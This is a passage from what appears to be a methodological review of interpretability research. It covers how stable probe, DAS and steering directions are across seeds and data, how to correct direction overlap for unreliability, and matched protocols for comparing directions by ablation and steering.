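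The theorem also doesn't account for the sampling of the concept examples, which are usually scarcer. If both sets are redrawn each time and are equally spread out, the variance of a mean difference is proportional to 1/n + 1/N, where n is the number of concept examples and N is the size of the other set. With n = 50, which is typical for the image concepts in this study, increasing N from 300 to infinity would lower the variance by only 14%. Wenkmann and Garreau confirm that adding concept examples also stabilises the direction.

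Their results also show that the product of the gradient and the probe weights, a simple measure of overlap, has a variance that falls as 1/N on any given input. The variance of the TCAV score, which is the share of inputs where this product is positive, often stops falling because some inputs have gradients almost perpendicular to the probe, and a tiny change in the probe flips the product's sign. It is therefore better to report the average product, or at least to average the TCAV score over several independent probes.

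### Many directions decode equally well

Some of the instability comes from redundancy in the model. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both equal z plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, where z is +1 or −1. A probe that reads only h₁ and one that reads only h₂ are each wrong about three times in ten million, though their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. A ridge penalty favours the mixture (0.71, 0.71), but a sample in which h₁ happens to be less noisy will tilt the probe towards h₁.

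If the model computes y = h₁, these three probes have overlaps of 1, 0 and 0.71 with the gradient, although all three decode the concept almost perfectly. The overlap depends on how the probe happened to weight the copies of the concept.

Language models do contain such copies. When *Beyond Accuracy* removed a language subspace, the accuracy of existing probes dropped almost to chance in some settings, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 100%. The existing probes had therefore relied on the language subspace, but new probes still worked after the removal because of the copies.

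### Restarting the causal search

The loss that DAS minimises can have many local minima, so restarts may give different subspaces even with the same data and model. Researchers often use restarts to choose the best run rather than to measure how much the subspaces vary. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in written-out addition. It compared three seeds of Boundless DAS on tuning problems before fixing the intervention, which then produced the intended answer on only 1.6% of new problems in one model and 12.5% in another. Checking whether the three seeds had found similar subspaces would have given useful evidence about why the intervention failed.

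Restarts can also differ because several directions have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with the Jacobian J, which here has one row for each logit. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, adding it to a steering vector v doesn't change the logits to first order, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. In the toy network with y = 3h₂, steering by (0, 1) or by (5, 1) raises y by 3, yet the cosine between the two vectors is 0.20.

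For one logit margin on one prompt, J has a single row, so its null space includes all but one dimension and the steering vector can't be unique. It is much less clear that a null space exists for all the logits on all prompts. A vocabulary usually has far more entries than the activation has coordinates, so the logits could be sensitive to every direction. v₀ would also have to be in the null space of J for every prompt.

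Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of directions are inert in the two models they tested. They get this figure by counting the directions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts, which measures variance, not sensitivity. With one activation per prompt, the count could not exceed 199 in any model. They acknowledge that they haven't checked whether these directions coincide with the null space. In contrast, Sarkar and Deka roughly estimate that Gemma-2-2B is sensitive to most directions.

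### Does adding a random vector test uniqueness?

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a mean difference v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and scored the outputs with trained classifiers. The two average scores differed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They conclude that the two vectors are equivalent and that there is therefore no special reason to treat v as the representation of the trait.

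This is a weak test, because random directions rarely affect any particular behaviour. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), swapping along one DAS direction shifted the tense a model used, but swapping along a random direction did not control it. If a random vector does nothing to formality, adding it to v leaves v's effect intact. The combined vector still contains all of v, and has a cosine of at least 0.71 with it when the added vector is no longer than v. Showing that v is replaceable would require a vector with no component along v that steers equally well.

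A second experiment comes closer to this by comparing v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. But two vectors that both fail to change a trait also get similar scores. This is a concern for sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, because vectors that point partly in opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions if either has a strong effect. The comparison also needs to show how far each score is from the unsteered score.

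In a third experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered on prompts like those used to compute v, and on others with new topics or genres. On the first kind, the difference between steering with v and with v plus a random vector reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but the measure is divided by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make it smaller.

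The logits give the clearest evidence against a large null space. Adding a random vector as long as v moved Qwen's logits 0.85 to 1.05 times as far as v did, and Llama's 0.54 to 0.84 times as far. A vector in the null space would hardly have moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise another ratio, the change in the logits from adding the random vector to v divided by the change from replacing v with a random vector. Replacing v is a bigger change by a factor of √2, so a model equally sensitive to all directions would give a ratio of 0.71. Four of the five ratios for Qwen are between 0.71 and 0.73, and the fifth is 0.67. Llama's are between 0.47 and 0.68, so Llama is at least somewhat less sensitive to the random vectors than to v.

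The argument still holds for narrow outputs. A formality score doesn't capture most of the changes in the logits. Many vectors can therefore produce the same score while making the model write different things. Fewer directions remain interchangeable as researchers measure a wider range of outputs.

DAS has some protection against this ambiguity because it uses the same unit vector to read the activation and to change it. Suppose the model uses direction a, while direction b has no variance and no effect. Tilting the DAS direction from a towards b by an angle θ shrinks both the reading and the change along a by a factor of cos θ, which leaves cos²θ of the effect. At 30°, the swap loses a quarter of its effect. Tilting raises the training loss noticeably until the answers are right with high confidence. After that, the loss is nearly flat, so restarts can stop at different angles. In the calendar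 study, restarts of the damage-trained search were 12° to 34° apart, and these differences are too small to explain the 88° angle to the probe.

### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every alternative. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. The researchers wrote two different programs for this task and tried every way of assigning the programs' intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with a perfect IIA, including some for each program. When they repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons and several other logical tasks, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the layers got wider. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect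 assignment.

Some of these alternatives may be compatible. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on, both locations are correct, but Méloux and colleagues count them as conflicting explanations. The two programs are harder to reconcile because they use different intermediate steps. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether large language models behave the same way. Here too, fewer explanations fit when a network had more to learn, in this case up to four tasks at once.

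### Features change, but their subspace may not

Training a sparse autoencoder also starts from a random point, but the model stays the same, so we can directly compare features from different seeds. Two features usually count as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 92% of features between seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 54% in one of 32,768 (which also allowed more features to be active at once). With only 15 features, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found 93% on average. Rankings of individual features from a large dictionary, such as those Tiwari and colleagues compared, therefore depend partly on the autoencoder's seed.

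In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Removing these unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fire.

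The unstable features changed between runs, but the subspace they spanned in one run also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. The data had 32 dimensions and combined 80 separate features with 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the separate features. For the other 20, the SAEs recovered a similar low-dimensional region but divided it up differently each time, so a given feature reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

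The GPT-2 result is less striking than the artificial one because the unstable features have an effective rank of about 60% of the activation's dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length, so that is the baseline for judging the match between runs.

Averaging over features also gives more stable results than selecting individual features. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects connected SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and averages their decoder vectors into a steering vector for each layer. Between two samples of examples, the selected connections had a Jaccard index of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another, while the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. If a probe overlaps with an SAE's subspace or average direction but not with particular features, the SAE's seed may be the reason.

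### Retraining the model

Two models trained from different seeds don't share coordinates, so the raw cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons. If we swap them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. But a concept that lay along (1, 0) now lies along (0, 1), and the cosine between the two directions is zero. More generally, we can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights.

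*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (Schiffman, 2026) studies three small transformers trained to predict a random process with four states. In each one, Schiffman looked for directions along which the activations vary and to which the output is sensitive. Three of the 64 dimensions were enough in every model, since keeping only those preserved accuracy and removing them reduced it to chance. The overlap score between the models' subspaces was 0.02 to 0.04, no higher than the 0.047 expected for random subspaces. But after the best linear matching, the values inside the subspaces correlated at about 0.99 across inputs.

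The task almost guarantees that correlation, so it is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The best prediction depends only on which of the four states the process is in, and a linear map with an offset can turn any four points that span three dimensions into any other four. The example is better evidence that raw overlap across models is uninformative.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested whether one model can use another's activations. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. These networks show grokking, meaning they memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later. Mehendale and Chopra then passed one trained network's hidden activations to another's output weights, both directly and after rotating the activations to match the second network's as closely as possible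 on training inputs.

| Source of the activations | Rotation | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with another seed | None | 1.0 |
| Network with another seed | Random | 0.9 |
| Network with another seed | Fitted | 95.8 |
| Untrained network | Fitted | 0.6 |
| Network trained on multiplication | Fitted | 1.4 |

Chance is about 1%. The controls show that the fitted rotation doesn't solve the task by itself. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the networks have the same representation in different orientations, but their data show that this isn't literally true. They also computed linear CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations and equals 1 if one set of activations is an exact rotation of another. It averaged 0.10 between trained networks, lower than the 0.14 between untrained ones. So the rotation preserves enough for the output weights to produce the right answer, but the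 activations as a whole remain very different.

The networks also differ in a way that arbitrary coordinates can't explain. They all receive inputs in the same format, so the input directions their first layers use are directly comparable. The subspaces spanned by these directions had an average cosine of 0.466 between networks, compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. Each network solves the task with waves of many frequencies, and its strongest frequencies differ from seed to seed.

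There are two sensible ways to compare directions across retrained models. The simpler way is to measure the overlap between the probe direction and the sensitive direction inside each model, then compare these overlaps. The other is to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's on the same inputs, then use it to carry directions across. A rotation transforms displacements and probe weights in the same way, but under a general invertible matrix M, a displacement v becomes Mv, while a linear function w, such as a probe's weights, becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw.

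### Correcting the overlap for unreliable directions

The reliability of a method is the average cosine between the directions it returns when we rerun it with new seeds or data. Suppose each run returns a mixture of a fixed true direction and a random error perpendicular to it:

estimated direction = √r × true direction + √(1 − r) × error.

Two runs with unrelated errors then have a cosine of about r, because only the true parts overlap. For the same reason, the cosine between an estimated probe direction and an estimated sensitive direction is

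observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_probe × r_search).

Charles Spearman published the same correction for correlations in 1904. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the square root of their product is 0.69, so even identical true directions would have an observed cosine of 0.69. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.20 by 0.69 gives a true cosine of about 0.29. The correction reduces the angle from 78° to 73°, so unreliability explains only a small part of the gap between the directions.

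The formula assumes independent errors. If researchers rerun the probe with new solver seeds but the same data, every run shares the same sampling error and the reliability may come out as 1. In the example, the corrected cosine would then be 0.22 instead of 0.29. Using the same prompts for the probe and the search causes the opposite problem, because a quirk of those prompts can shift both directions the same way and raise the observed cosine.

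The formula also assumes that each method has one true direction. Suppose a search finds one of two perpendicular directions, each half the time, and a perfectly reliable probe matches one of them. The cosine with the probe is 1 in half the runs and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.5. The search has a reliability of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71, which describes neither solution. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to look at all the cosines between reruns before averaging them. The formula also doesn't correct for consistent bias, and a badly regularised probe may return nearly the same wrong direction every time.

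If the errors are independent, averaging the directions from m runs raises the reliability from r to mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). Averaging five probes that each have a reliability of 0.6 gives a direction with a reliability of 0.88, which raises the ceiling in the example from 0.69 to 0.84. If the sign of a direction is arbitrary, one has to align the signs before averaging. The correction doesn't carry over directly to overlap scores for subspaces, so it is safer to report the scores between reruns next to the score between methods.

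### A replication design

Varying only one thing between reruns, such as the training seed, can make an uncertain difference look settled. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with human brain scans. In one visual region, all five networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, each with a different seed, matched the brain better than any untrained network. But the interval for the difference (untrained minus trained), computed by resampling the images, ran from −0.014 to 0.004, which includes zero.

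The following design separates the sources of variation in an overlap between a probe and a DAS direction.

1. Refit one probe from several starting weights on the same data. If the directions differ, add a penalty or train for longer until they agree. This variation is a fault to remove, so it needs no place in the later steps.
2. Draw five data samples for each model, and split each into separate halves for the probe and the search. If many prompts share an entity or a template, keep them together in one sample, since near-copies make the samples look more alike than new data would be.
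3. Run the search from three random starts on each sample. Keep every run that passes a threshold on validation data set in advance, rather than only the best one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on four models trained from different seeds, measuring each overlap inside its own model.

This takes 60 searches and, after the first step, only 20 probes. Several starts per model are important because a failed search can look like a difference between models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) searched for the same algorithm in copies of Pythia-410m trained from five seeds, and the search failed on one copy that had learned the task. The paper attributes the failure to poor training of the alignment map rather than to the model.

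The average over three starts still contains a third of the variance between starts, so we have to subtract that before attributing the rest to the data. Suppose the overlaps have a variance of 0.0036 between starts on the same sample, and the sample averages have a variance of 0.0040 within a model. The data then account for 0.0040 − 0.0036/3 = 0.0028. If the averages for the four models have a variance of 0.0010, the training seed accounts for 0.0010 − 0.0028/5 − 0.0036/15 = 0.0002. The standard deviations are then 0.06 for the search, 0.05 for the data and 0.01 for the training seed, although the training seed figure is very rough because it comes from only four models. With these values, more data and more starts would improve the estimate much more than training a fifth model. Most large language models have only one trained version, so researchers can estimate the variation from the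 search and the data but not from the training seed, and the result applies only to that version.

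## Testing both directions by ablation and steering

An overlap score measures only how closely two directions align. Ablation and steering directly test how the output changes when activations change along them. The comparison is fair only if both directions are treated the same way, but a change of the same length can be a small disturbance along one direction and a large one along another.

### What steering and removal each show

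For small pushes along a direction u, the effect of steering depends on g·u, the slope of the output along u, where g is the gradient. A direction that steers well with small pushes over many prompts therefore has a large average g·u. Large pushes can also act through parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Steering shows that the direction can change the output, but it doesn't show that the concept's ordinary variation along that direction does so.

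Ablation tests whether the output depends on what the activation already contains along the direction. Steering along a direction can change the output even when ablating it does not. In Llama-3, a logistic probe at layer 12 detected sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data. Subtracting larger and larger multiples of the probe direction steadily reduced sycophancy, but ablating the direction by projecting it out had no detectable effect.

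Projecting out the mean difference at the same layer did reduce sycophancy, so the earlier ablation failed because of the probe's direction, not because of the concept. A probe's weights are a filter for separating the classes, and projecting out their direction can leave much of the difference between the class means, which later layers can still use.

Removing a direction can also have no effect because the model stores the same information in two places. Suppose y = max(h₁, h₂), and both coordinates are 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Setting either one alone to zero never changes y, but setting both to zero removes the concept's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing a model's main circuit for a task and then testing which of the remaining components have become important. A similar test for a probe direction and a DAS direction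 is to ablate each alone and then both together. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the two may be backups for each other, though general damage to the network can also cause this.

Some directions that seem to compensate for an ablation were already active before it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the True/False margin. The researchers gradually replaced these neurons' values with those from the opposite statement and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. For 52 of them, the contribution changed almost linearly in the opposite direction to the neurons' signal. These directions had opposed the correct answer in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the signal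 did.

If the main neurons add 5 to a margin and a later neuron that depends on them subtracts 2, removing the main neurons' signal lowers the margin by 3. That is the correct total effect, but it understates their direct contribution of 5. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the directions are not a random sample.

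Later layers can also use other positions to restore removed information. One precaution is to ablate at every layer and position, as *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) did with directions for empathy in three models. The effect on judged empathy was small compared with ablating five random directions, except for one direction in Gemma. However, the sample size was only 15, so the test could easily have missed moderate effects.

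### A matched protocol

A fair test of a probe direction and a sensitive direction has the following steps.

1. Intervene at the same layer and token positions, with subspaces of the same rank.
2. For ablation, replace each projection with its average over inputs balanced for the concept, and report how much of the activation changes.
3. For steering, set the strength separately for each direction so that all of them disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.
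4. Put random directions through the same steps, some drawn uniformly and some drawn to match the activation covariance.
5. Check that the outputs are still well formed.
6. Repeat the steering at several strengths and in both directions.
7. Measure the final effects on prompts that played no part in fitting the directions or choosing the strengths.

The replacement value matters because zero can be far from anything the model normally produces. Ahmad and colleagues express every ablation as a dose. If a is the projection for one input and m is the midpoint between that input and its opposite, replacing a with v gives

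dose = (v − m) / (a − m).

A dose of 1 leaves the input unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two classes, and −1 gives the input the opposite value. Suppose true statements have a projection of 12 and false ones 8, so the midpoint m is 10. Zero ablation sets both projections to 0, which is a dose of −5 for true statements and +5 for false ones. This pushes both strongly towards "false" instead of removing the distinction. Mean ablation gives the intended dose of 0 if half the statements are true. If 80% are true, the mean is 11.2 and the doses are 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, so most of the signal in true statements remains and false statements move towards "true".

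For steering, equal lengths are not equal doses either. *SteerCheck* derives the relation between a push's side effects and its intended effect. A small push of strength c along a unit vector v changes the next-token predictions by a KL divergence of about ½c²(vᵀFv), where F is the Fisher information, the same matrix as Picozzi's G. It changes the behaviour score by about c(g·v). Fixing the divergence at κ and eliminating c gives

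effect ≈ √(2κ) × (g·v) / √(vᵀFv).

Suppose one direction has a slope g·v of 2 and a vᵀFv of 16, while another has a slope of 1 and a vᵀFv of 1. If the pushes have equal length, the first direction moves the behaviour score twice as far as the second. If the pushes are scaled to have equal side effects, the first moves it only half as far, because 2/√16 is 0.5 and 1/√1 is 1. Researchers estimate side effects on neutral text, so pushes matched there may still disturb the task prompts to different degrees.

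The choice of control directions can change the conclusion of a steering test. *SteerCheck* steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy along a mean-difference direction, which raised the score by 4.23. It compared this result with those from three families of 320 control directions at the same side effect.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Draws that beat the mean difference | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
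|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the top 8 principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Mean differences with randomly flipped signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The strictest control partly duplicated the direction being tested. The four draws that beat the mean difference had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with that difference, so their success is little evidence that unrelated directions work as well. Studies that use such controls should report the controls' cosines with the tested direction.

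The average effect of random directions is much too weak a baseline. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found an average gain of 0.124 from steering along mean differences, and close to zero for three kinds of control, including one matched for side effects. Random directions push behaviour one way about as often as the other, so their average would be near zero even if each had a large effect. It is better to compare a direction's effect with the spread of effects across random directions.

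Checking the outputs by eye or by rule is essential, because automatic scores can count nonsense as success. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, steered a model to follow one of two conflicting instructions. At one setting, the scoring program reported 28% compliance although 98% of the outputs were repetition loops. In another case, it counted a reply that had shifted into the future tense as present tense because the reply contained no past-tense verbs.

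Reversing the direction is another easy check. In *SteerCheck*, adding the negated vector changed the score by −3.90 on average, nearly equal and opposite to the original effect. However, the score moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 test prompts.

### From the best probe to the best steering direction

Early comparisons tested only the probe direction and the mean difference. Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) and Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2024) found that the mean difference can steer better than the probe direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole family of directions between a regularised discriminant and the mean difference, holding the side effect fixed.

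They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The truthfulness data were true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed 14 directions for each model and concept from half the data and tested them on the other half.

The probing score was the AUROC. To measure steering, Sadeghi and Becker added each direction at six strengths, from the last token of the prompt onward. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones.

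They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence in next-token predictions on 200 Wikipedia sentences. They set the budget to the divergence that the mean difference caused at one chosen strength, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. They then used interpolation to estimate each direction's steering effect at that budget.

The best probes, with a penalty λ near the average within-class variance per coordinate, had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives directions much closer to the mean difference. Gemma is the most extreme case, because its mean differences barely detect either concept (0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) but still steer the model.

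Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In each, they compared the directions within one standard error of the best probe with those within one standard error of the best steering direction. The steering range lay further towards the mean difference in 59 combinations, and in 55 of these the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had no steering effect. The pattern is very consistent, although the 60 tests aren't independent because they come from neighbouring layers of three models.

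It is much less clear how well the best probe steers, and whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. In the main experiment, the probe and the steering prompts used different texts. For sentiment, for example, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only 24. A control experiment used the same texts for both. The table gives each direction's steering effect as a ratio to that of the mean difference, so 1 means equally strong. "Near-probe" is the direction with λ equal to the average variance. "Best" is the direction that steered best on one half of the test data, with its effect measured on the other half.

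| Concept | Model | Near-probe, main | Near-probe, same texts | Best, main | Best, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In the main experiment, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference did. With the same texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The near-probe direction also lost much of its effect on sentiment, so its good performance in the main experiment depended largely on the mismatch between texts.

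The mean difference did not always steer best. For truthfulness in Gemma, the near-probe direction steered better, because removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19. Even there, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. A method that rotates activations towards the direction, rather than adding it, also preserved the order of the two ranges in all four cases where it could reach the side-effect budget.

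Most of the steering curves can be explained by a simple model in which only the component of the steering vector along the mean difference affects behaviour. The model predicts that the effect equals the direction's cosine with the mean difference times the strength that the budget allows. These predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 to 1.00. They fit the truthfulness results in Llama and Qwen best, and underestimate several of the sentiment effects.

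In Llama, steering along the near-probe direction had 21% of the effect on truthfulness that steering along the mean difference had, even though the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. Its effect per unit length was therefore only about 15% as large. This indicates that, for this margin and these prompts, the average gradient has a much larger dot product with the mean difference than with the near-probe direction. Sadeghi and Becker didn't ablate the directions, so their results don't show whether the model depends on either one.

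They also tested a third concept, whether the model can reach the correct answer to a factual question. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently across samples, but only 2 to 5 points more often on questions they had consistently answered wrongly. A random direction with the same side effect added 1 to 9 points on the inconsistent errors. The split between probing and steering was less clear here, because the best probe direction had 73% to 100% of the mean difference's effect on those errors.

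### Carrying directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, with no concept labels. They used these maps to transfer mean differences as displacements and probes as linear functions.

A probe transferred from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, the probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance.

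Part of the gap comes from the AUROC scale, which compresses differences near 1. When separation is measured as the distance between the two classes' scores in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it and were ahead in nine cases instead of 11. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

A direction transferred from another model can steer the target model without resembling the target's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker transferred the sentiment mean differences from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. One had a cosine of −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference and the other −0.17, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's mean difference seems to consist mostly of components unrelated to sentiment. The transferred directions point away from those components but share the part that affects sentiment.

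### Other tests from 2026

In the instruction experiment, Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a system instruction and a user instruction that contradicted each other, such as one to answer in JSON and one to answer in plain text. Probes could predict which instruction the model would follow. They tested steering on four such conflicts, with 768 outputs per setting, and counted compliance only among well-formed outputs.

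Without steering, the model followed the system instruction 13.2% of the time. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes, a discriminant with almost no regularisation, raised this to only 15.6%. Steering along the average of four logistic probes, one per conflict, raised it to 53.0%. At a strength of 5, the individual probes reached 11% to 26%, while their average reached 39.5%. Averaging probably strengthens what the four probes share and cancels what is specific to JSON or verb tense. With the averaged direction, six of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order exceeded 65%, but the other two hardly responded at any strength.

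The effect also depended on the steering strength. Compliance under the averaged direction rose to 45.6% at a strength of 6, peaked at 7, then levelled off before repetition became severe at 10. Testing only one strength could have made the direction's effect look modest or destructive.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether a model's internal signal that it is heading for a correct answer can improve its reasoning. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve, with explicit backtracking, an arithmetic puzzle in which six numbers are combined to reach a target. By the end of a solution, probes predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of about 0.94.

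Steering didn't reliably help. In tests on 256 puzzles, steering attention heads along mean differences fixed at most five wrong answers while spoiling four correct ones, and steering all 22 heads along probe directions fixed three and spoiled seven. Vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely didn't reliably help either, fixing five and spoiling three in their best result. Because these vectors also failed, the experiment isn't good evidence that the probes in particular found the wrong direction. A fixed vector may be unable to improve performance on this task, because the right next step depends on the numbers in each puzzle.

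In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared detecting and controlling directions in Gemma 2 2B, which often invents answers to questions about places that don't exist. They built one detecting direction by subtracting the model's output weights for confident opening words from those for cautious ones. They built the controlling direction the same way, subtracting the weights for words that begin compliant answers from those for words that begin refusals. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, compared with a typical 0.02 for random directions. A second detecting direction, computed from mean activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the controlling direction.

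Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models. They take this consistency as a sign of a general gap between detection and control, but it may result more from overlap in the word lists than from the models. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the words' output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

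The detecting direction also had some effect on behaviour, cutting invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The direction from mean activations made the model refuse less, the opposite of the intended effect. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. They could switch off a formatting habit completely, even though the mean-activation direction was again nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked.

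*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found a similar separation for personal values in Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes detected an emphasis on a given value with an average F1 score of 0.78 (1 is perfect). The average absolute cosine between the probe directions and the mean differences that steered the model was 0.025 to 0.037, about two to three times the 0.012 expected for random directions. Cosines this low are common between probe directions and steering directions for the same concept, so they can't replace a steering test.

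### Both mismatches in one network

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image, which it did with 100% accuracy. The model divides the image into square patches and processes them through 12 layers, together with a summary token from which it reads its answer. Huang and Chang then swapped activations between images with different counts and, separately, trained linear probes to predict the count.

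In the middle layers, swapping the activation of a single shape could change the network's output even when that shape appeared at the same place in both images. The output for an image with one shape became "2" if the activation came from an image with two. But probes predicted the count poorly in those layers, and exceeded 90% accuracy only in the last layers, where swaps had no effect.

The summary token's effect had the opposite timing. Swapping it changed the answer only in the last layers, even though probes predicted the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention keeps writing information from the shapes into the summary token, which would explain why an earlier swap has little effect. If so, this is the kind of backup pathway that makes removal tests misleading.

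The middle-layer activations seem to carry a rough signal that other shapes are present, rather than an exact count that the probes missed. When Huang and Chang replaced activations from a one-shape image with activations from a four-shape image, swapping one shape's activation gave an answer of 2. Swapping two gave 3 at some layers, but swapping three never gave 4.

These experiments replaced all the numbers at a position, so they don't show which directions are responsible. A direct comparison would swap only the probe's direction in the middle layers, then everything except that direction. If the second swap changes the answer and the first doesn't, the network uses something at that position that the probe doesn't capture.

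## What an overlap result permits one to claim

Comparing a probe direction with the directions a model is sensitive to gives their overlap, the effects of ablating and steering along the probe direction, and how much these results vary between seeds. The table lists the strongest claim that each main combination of results supports. "Above" means that the overlap is higher than a baseline matched to the activations and the method. An ablation or steering effect counts only if it is larger than the effect of giving random directions the same treatment.

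| Overlap | Ablation | Steering | Stable over seeds | Strongest claim | Rival explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Effect | Effect | Yes | On these prompts, the output depends on the activation along this direction, and changing it moves the output as predicted | The direction carries something that accompanies the concept, such as the model's coming answer |
| Above | Effect | None | Yes | The output depends on something along this direction | Ablation damages the model in general |
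| Above | None | Effect | Yes | Pushing along this direction can change the output | The push works through units that ordinary inputs don't activate |
| Above | None | None | Yes | The two directions are more alike than chance predicts | Both methods favour the same few directions whatever the concept |
| At baseline | Effect | Effect | Yes | The output depends on this direction, although the overlap measure missed it | Both edits push activations outside their normal range |
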